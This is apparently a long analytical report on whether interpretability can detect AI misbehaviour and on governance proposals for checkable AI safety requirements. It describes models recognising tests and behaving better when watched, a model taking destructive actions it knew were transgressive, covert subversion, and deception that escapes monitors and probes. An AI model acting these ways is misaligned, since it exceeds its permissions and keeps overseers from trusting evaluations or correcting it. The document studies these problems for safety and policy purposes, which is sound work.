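*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The researchers fed 300 film reviews to an untrained version of BERT, a language model, whose weights were random. They then trained a probe on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the probe did better than chance. This is possible because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "wonderful". The probe's accuracy shows that information about sentiment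 is present in the activations, but not that the network computes or uses it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible results on random networks as well as trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some parts randomised performed almost as well as fully trained ones. A good score for readable features is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the concepts a model uses.

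Causal tests are stronger evidence but can also mislead. In studies of small networks, many incompatible explanations passed causal tests, sometimes in random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that, as a control, researchers run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and report how much stronger the result is on the trained one. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and shrinks many of the others. The control is practical for auditors because they can make as many randomised copies of a network as they need, whereas neuroscientists can't do this with brains. A developer's alarm for unauthorised actions should work much better on the trained network, since a random one hasn't learned to represent what a user has permitted. If the alarm works nearly as well on the random copy, it is probably reacting to words such as "password".

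An explanation that beats the control can still be wrong, because several explanations can beat it equally well. Auditors would then need further experiments for which the explanations predict different results.

### What internal checks have changed at Anthropic

Anthropic has used internal evidence mainly to check how far it can trust its own tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the company found that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. This figure excludes any tests it recognised without showing it.

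For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, then checked its behaviour in long conversations and in honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion should make it behave worse.

They repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to the result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the representations made the model modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than its evaluations suggested.

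The company also offered a less worrying explanation. The model may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the experiment disabled a useful skill. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to replay real misuse attempts from the product's records, with and without the suppression. If the suppression made the model more helpful to real wrongdoers, the representations would also be helping it recognise misuse outside tests.

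The suppression was also incomplete. It made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on awareness the model didn't put into words. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean either that awareness matters little or that most of it remained.

If researchers could fully suppress a model's ability to recognise tests, ordinary tests would become more informative. In the earlier example, a model that recognised 90% of tests could have a real failure rate eight times the simple bound. Reducing recognition to 50% would lower that factor to 1.6. But the tests would then apply to a modified model that no customer uses, so the developer would have to show that the modification had changed nothing else.

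Anthropic has since applied internal methods to more of its work. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that sampled training transcripts and used sparse autoencoder features for deception, cheating and awareness of tests. Sparse autoencoders did poorly in AuditBench, but this task was easier because they only had to help researchers choose which transcripts to examine. A miss therefore left the researchers no worse off than before.

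Internal evidence from Claude Mythos 5 is directly relevant to the coding agent. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it knew the actions were transgressive. If the model was aware of this, it wasn't simply confused about its permissions, and clearer instructions alone are unlikely to fix the problem. The evidence for the actions themselves came from observing its behavior.

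Evidence from inside a model does not give a simple rule for release. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. This had only modest effects on behaviour so far, and Anthropic treated it as a trend to watch. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent models. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment was still "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties".

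The clearest consequence was the warning about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic still released the model. That was defensible because the effect was modest and had two possible explanations. But if a developer sees the result before deciding how large an effect would stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether the internal check could ever have stopped it.

### Activation probes at OpenAI

OpenAI uses internal evidence during operation. Its activation probes only select what a reviewing model examines next, so they can be useful even with a high false-alarm rate, but their misses matter more.

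OpenAI could estimate those misses well, because the reviewing model also checks a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Suppose the probes flag 900 violations in a month, and the 5% sample contains another 5. All the unflagged activity then probably contains about 100, so the probes caught about 900 of 1,000 violations, or 90%. Unlike the AuditBench rates, this rate would apply to misbehaviour that nobody planted.

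But the reviewing model can only count what it detects in the agent's reasoning and actions. If an agent deceives its users without leaving any sign in the text, both the probes and the reviewer may miss it, and the calculated rate would still be 90%. The sample can show whether probes are a good substitute for reading everything, but not how well they detect what a reader would never notice.

The alert times that Business Today reported for the Hugging Face replay and the September incident don't settle this either, because they are results for the whole monitoring system.

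### Whether internal evidence should be more than one layer

Neel Nanda has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception in advanced models but is worth having as one of several layers of defence. A large part of his argument is that nobody can show that a detector is reliable without trustworthy examples of what it should detect. Even so, he and his co-authors Smith and Chughtai write that a detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk. Developers could use it in safety tests, in deployment, or to help people judge a model's answers.

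How much an internal method adds depends on whether it catches the flaws that other checks miss. If behavioural tests miss 10% of serious flaws, and an internal method finds half of those, only 5% get through. AuditBench gives some reason to suspect that the two may often miss the same flaws. On the models that were hardest to audit through chat, nine of the twelve additional tools made the results worse, and none improved them by more than about two percentage points.

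People who expect more from interpretability argue that behavioural tests can't expose a sufficiently capable deceiver, because it would behave exactly like an honest model whenever anyone was checking. Only its internals could reveal the difference. Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making black-box networks understandable, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). His company was investing in Goodfire at the time.

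This is a good argument for funding the research. It shows that internal evidence would be extremely valuable against such a model, but not that anyone can obtain it. Nanda also doesn't argue that behavioural tests are better. Asking a model follow-up questions to catch it in a lie has the same problem with labels.

The two sides disagree mainly about how fully researchers can eventually explain a model. Anyone using a probe has to know its error rates, because the probe itself doesn't show why it should be right. An engineer with a full map of the coding agent might not need those rates. She could trace how the user's permission enters the decision to run a command and check that nothing bypasses it, much as the gateway's engineer does. If Cammarata is right that mapping whole networks is becoming possible, internal evidence could one day support this kind of argument. For now, developers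 have only partial explanations and need error rates to know how far to trust them.

### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

Goodfire now has a chance to test its methods on frontier models during training. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI with deep access to its models, including internal signals from training. They will look for known risks and abnormal behaviour, especially problems that conventional monitoring may miss.

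The results could be much more informative than another benchmark, because nobody will have planted the flaws. But ITPro notes that the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Both companies therefore have reasons to publicise successes, so readers will also need to know the number of false leads.

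Limited access could restrict what the assessors find. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Talking to employees could matter a good deal for Goodfire, because an odd pattern in a model's activations may have an innocent explanation that only the people who trained the model know.

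### What would settle the matter

The most persuasive evidence would be flaws that arose on their own and that an internal method found before behavioural tests confirmed them. Goodfire or another auditor could use the coding agent's activations to predict, for example, that it ignores a prohibition when the user seems to be in a hurry. A separate team would then test the prediction on new tasks. The auditor should record every prediction before it is tested, including those that later fail, because one impressive success means little if fifty other predictions were wrong.

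Developers could also estimate a detection rate for natural flaws by having two teams examine the same new model for the same number of hours. One would work mainly from the internals and the other only from behaviour, and neither would see the other's findings until both had finished. Suppose the internal team finds 12 flaws that later tests confirm, the behavioural team finds 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The internal team then found 8 of the behavioural team's 20, which suggests a detection rate of about 40%. If the two teams' chances of finding a flaw are independent, the estimated total is

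12 × 20 / 8 = 30 flaws

Together the teams found 24 flaws, so about six probably remain. But some flaws are easier for everyone to find, which makes the teams' findings overlap more than they would by chance. The true detection rate is then lower than 40%, and more than six flaws remain.

The four flaws that only the internal team found would matter most for the dispute between Nanda and his critics. If internal teams kept finding flaws that behavioural teams missed in one model after another, including models trained in new ways, developers would have good reason to give real weight in a safety case to an internal team finding no flaws. If internal teams found only what behavioural teams also found, the money would be better spent on more behavioural testing.

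## Whether a requirement to understand a model can be written so that others can check it

A developer can decide for itself how much to trust what researchers find inside its model, but regulators, customers and rival companies need a written requirement and a way to tell whether the developer has met it. A requirement such as "The developer must understand the coding agent before releasing it" is of little use to them, because a developer could sincerely claim to meet it while knowing very little about the agent.

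To be checkable, a requirement has to answer four questions:

- What does somebody measure?
- What result is good enough?
- Who verifies the result?
- What happens if the developer falls short?

A requirement about understanding could answer all four. People who understand a system can predict what it will do in new situations, so an assessor could test understanding by testing predictions. The developer would hand over its explanation of how the coding agent decides whether it has permission. The assessor would design new tasks, use the explanation to predict whether the agent will exceed its permission in each one, and then run the tasks to check the predictions.

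If the agent stays within its permissions on 99% of tasks, someone who always predicts good behaviour is right 99% of the time without understanding the agent. The g-mean² score that researchers use for monitors avoids this problem, because someone who never predicts a violation catches none and scores zero. The requirement might be that the developer can't release the agent until the predictions score at least 0.8 and score higher than those of people who have seen only the agent's past behaviour. Existing laws and the main proposals of November 2026 don't require this much.

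### What existing laws require

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a checkable requirement to understand a model. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and does not apply yet. Providers will have to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. In practice, this means supplying instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and what deployers need to interpret its output. The instructions will have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only where applicable.

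Suppose a hiring tool gives an applicant 62 out of 100. The provider could state how applicants with similar scores later performed and how often the tool is wrong. The employer could then interpret the score, even though neither company knows how the network arrived at it. The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. National authorities have no fixed measure of "sufficiently", though they can check the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

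Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include today's frontier models. Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. Signatories define their own risk tiers, decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code mentions techniques for making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent only as one example of a safeguard a company might choose. The AI Office can ask for access to a model and evaluate it, which could include examining its internals, but neither text specifies what officials should expect to find there. The European Commission can fine a provider and ask it to withdraw a model.

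California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer can report such deception only if it detects it, and the law sets no standard for how well developers must be able to detect it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

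A company could comply with all these rules without being able to explain a single decision its model makes. This is reasonable because nobody can yet fully explain a frontier model, so a law that required a full explanation would ban such models outright, much as the Future of Life Institute's top tier would. Developers can already produce documents and test results that officials can check.

Officials can check that a document exists much more easily than they can check its argument. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". A company may reasonably keep its legal promises apart from its wider goals, so having two documents doesn't prove evasion.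 Still, a law that penalises developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

### Pachocki's milestone

In his 22 November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". He expects that, as models improve, current methods of auditing alignment will get worse and models will recognise tests and training more often. He also thinks AI's contribution to alignment and monitoring will probably come too slowly to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

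Pachocki defines the limit much more clearly than the milestone. The limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements, while his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Suppose a company builds a monitor that reads activations and catches 70% of staged violations, where a chain-of-thought monitor catches 60%. Readers of the essay couldn't tell whether this monitor would qualify as the successor, and a company that wanted to move on would have an incentive to claim that it did. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

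Pachocki was asking companies to negotiate a standard, so it is fairer to read his essay as an agenda for talks than as an incomplete rule. He wants the standard to state concretely what companies must achieve before going past the first limit. He also wants shared norms for evaluating new models, and he wants red teams to have attacked the safety cases for those models by the time anyone first uses the models. Companies that accepted the whole agenda would still have to agree on most of the specific requirements.

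### Altman and Brockman's first threshold

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman narrowed the question in an essay published through OpenAI. They wrote that the criteria for going beyond the first capability threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

This is an improvement, since researchers already have tests of monitorability, and companies could agree on a pass mark, such as catching 95% of staged violations. However, the essay does not give a pass mark or say who would verify compliance or what the penalty for failing would be. It accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, but does not say who would make those judgements.

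Altman and Brockman also want evolving limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. These limits would be harder to check than monitorability. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but OpenAI's figures compare models with each other, not with people.

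They argue for shared standards partly because OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules. They say its September pause in training put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. A shared standard would help only if somebody checked that the other companies followed it, so this is also a strong argument for naming a verifier.

### Scores that companies would try to influence

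If a perplexity score decides whether a company may proceed, the company will want its models to look less capable than they are. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own code. Pachocki acknowledges that GPT-2 and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given the data used to train them. A company could exploit this by training on less code and more biology, though this would make its coding products somewhat worse.

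It could also put more effort into later training, whose effects perplexity mostly doesn't measure. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would probably still have allowed GPT-5.2.

A monitorability requirement creates the opposite incentive. A company could train the coding agent to mention its violations on tasks like those in the test without making it more likely to mention them elsewhere. To prevent this, the assessor would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them after each use.

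Diario TI notes that third parties also can't verify the published perplexity figures, because the figures come from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki chose that code because OpenAI relies on it most, and he thinks companies that commit to transparency can find measures that work across companies. An assessor could collect recent unpublished text, run each company's base model on it inside the company, and publish the error per byte. The text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

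A perplexity limit may still be no worse than the alternatives. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing AI but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computation more efficiently. If developers learned to train ten times as efficiently, a model just under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be roughly as capable as one that used 10²⁸ before. The amount of computation used would not reflect this gain, but perplexity probably would. Both OpenAI essays propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would also make the limit harder to evade.

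### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier. He published the essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman's. Mynavi News gives the details of his five principles:

- Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and publish serious incidents.
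- Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, authorities can block its release or its internal training and use.
- Independent evaluators get employee-like access to verify a company's safety measures.
- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
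- Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

This plan is much clearer than OpenAI's about who verifies and what happens after a failure. It doesn't require a developer to understand its model, although its waiting period, meant to give human researchers time to study a new model's properties, comes close. An inspector with access to the company's logs could easily verify the wait, but a company could wait 90 days and learn nothing. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027.

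The level of acceptable risk is less clear. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico had obtained. The draft would let authorities block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with the same figures. In the notation P(H | C) ≤ r, these figures define the harm H but do not set the tolerance r. Almost any capable model could contribute to a billion-dollar accident with some tiny probability, so an authority would still have to decide what probability is too high.

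Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would conduct them and decide whether a report is good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. Amodei's plan has two partial safeguards against gaming. Evaluators inside the company could compare the report with what its staff do, and a company that complied with the law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care, for instance if the coding agent wiped a hospital's records. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and Amodei doesn't think liability is enough.

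Some critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would make the consequence of failure clear, but officials would still need a way to measure controllability and a threshold for the ban.

### Companies or governments as the judge

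As Diario TI observes, the November plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Amodei wants the decision made by law, with public authorities able to stop a company that disagrees. In California and under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer writes much of its own standard and officials enforce it.

Companies know the technology best and could probably agree on a technical measure sooner than a legislature, but they can also leave an agreement. Infocom reports that Amodei argues it takes only one company abandoning its voluntary commitments to endanger the public. Legislation also faces obstacles. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and he cites competition with China as a reason for lighter ones. Amodei would have federal law set a minimum, so that California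 (with SB 53) and Illinois (with SB 315) could go further in most areas.

The plans are partly compatible. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step toward a common measure of capability. A legislature could adopt a measure that companies had developed and tried out among themselves, then add an independent verifier and penalties.

### Verification without publishing secrets

A verifier may need to see code, training data and security measures that a company has good reason to keep from competitors. Embedded evaluators examine this material inside the company and publish their conclusions without disclosing it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify safety practices, investigate and report incidents, and help assess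 training processes as well as finished models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, access depends on what each assessment needs. It can include saved versions of models, the code and data behind them, the systems that monitor them, and conversations with the staff who worked on them.

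Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The fourth claim is about monitorability, so Apollo's work could show in practice how to verify the condition Altman and Brockman want at the first threshold. The claim about internal use is harder to establish, because Apollo will depend heavily on OpenAI's monitoring records, which may not contain the attempts the monitors missed. The quoted terms also set no pass mark, such as the share of subversive reasoning a monitor must detect, and don't commit OpenAI to any particular action if Apollo rejects a claim.

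Apollo will publish two reports, including any questions it could not assess. If OpenAI has confidential evidence redacted, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

These terms are better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Readers will still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. How much they should trust those conclusions depends on how independent the evaluator is and how often OpenAI withholds information.

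The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer assessment with broader access may follow in early 2027.

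Mowshowitz calls the projects valuable but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He objects that the engagements are short and that the evaluators have limited access to employees and their messages. He also objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn argue that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and wondering why they needed to, given Altman's public commitment.

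OpenAI says its protocols have to balance access with security and confidentiality. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. They may fulfill it, but Altman's pledge went further. When a company and its evaluators agree on the scope beforehand, the evaluators can miss problems outside it. If the coding agent misbehaved in a smaller training run, METR could evaluate the largest run very well and never learn of it, while an employee might hear about it from a colleague.

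Mowshowitz sees a similar shortfall across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies want to protect their intellectual property even when they have no safety failures to hide. A law like Amodei's could specify the minimum access evaluators must get, so that they would not have to negotiate for it.

### The planned standards body

Companies also need somewhere to agree on measures and limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the work on 15 September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave the body's proposed name and reported that it is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*,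 they decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. It works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and because most brokers who deal with the public have to join. Without government oversight or compulsory membership, the AI body could define measures and appoint verifiers, but a company facing a serious penalty could leave. Governments could prevent this by requiring membership, and large customers could refuse to buy from non-members.

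Three leading companies would also be writing rules for their future competitors. An assessment like Apollo's takes about two person-years of outside work, plus the company's own staff time, which is a minor burden for OpenAI but a heavy one for a company of fifty people. Amodei proposes limiting the rules to frontier developers, which would reduce this problem. Altman and Brockman say that standards should also accommodate different technical approaches.

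A common capability limit could help smaller companies by making the leaders wait while others catch up. But if the companies set the limit just above what the leaders' current models can do, no rival could overtake the leaders until everyone agreed to raise it. Smaller developers and independent experts would therefore need a real say in where the limit goes.

The table compares the laws, the proposals and Apollo's assessment on the four questions. "Open" means the proposal leaves the answer to later decisions.

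| Rule or proposal | Measure | Sufficient level | Verifier | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information that helps deployers interpret outputs | "Sufficiently" transparent | Usually the provider, with checks by national authorities | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | Largely the company's own risk tiers | AI Office | Fines or a request to withdraw the model |
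| California's SB 53 | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | Mostly the developer's own framework | State officials, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measures, plus a milestone in understanding and monitoring | Open | Open | No crossing of the limit, penalty open |
| Altman and Brockman's first threshold | Perplexity and other evaluations, plus monitorability | Open | Open | No progress past the threshold, penalty open |
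| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessments, tests, audits and waiting time | 60 to 90 days for the wait, otherwise open | Agencies, licensed third parties and embedded evaluators | Authorities can block training, internal use or release |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | No published pass mark | Apollo | Published findings, with possible redactions |
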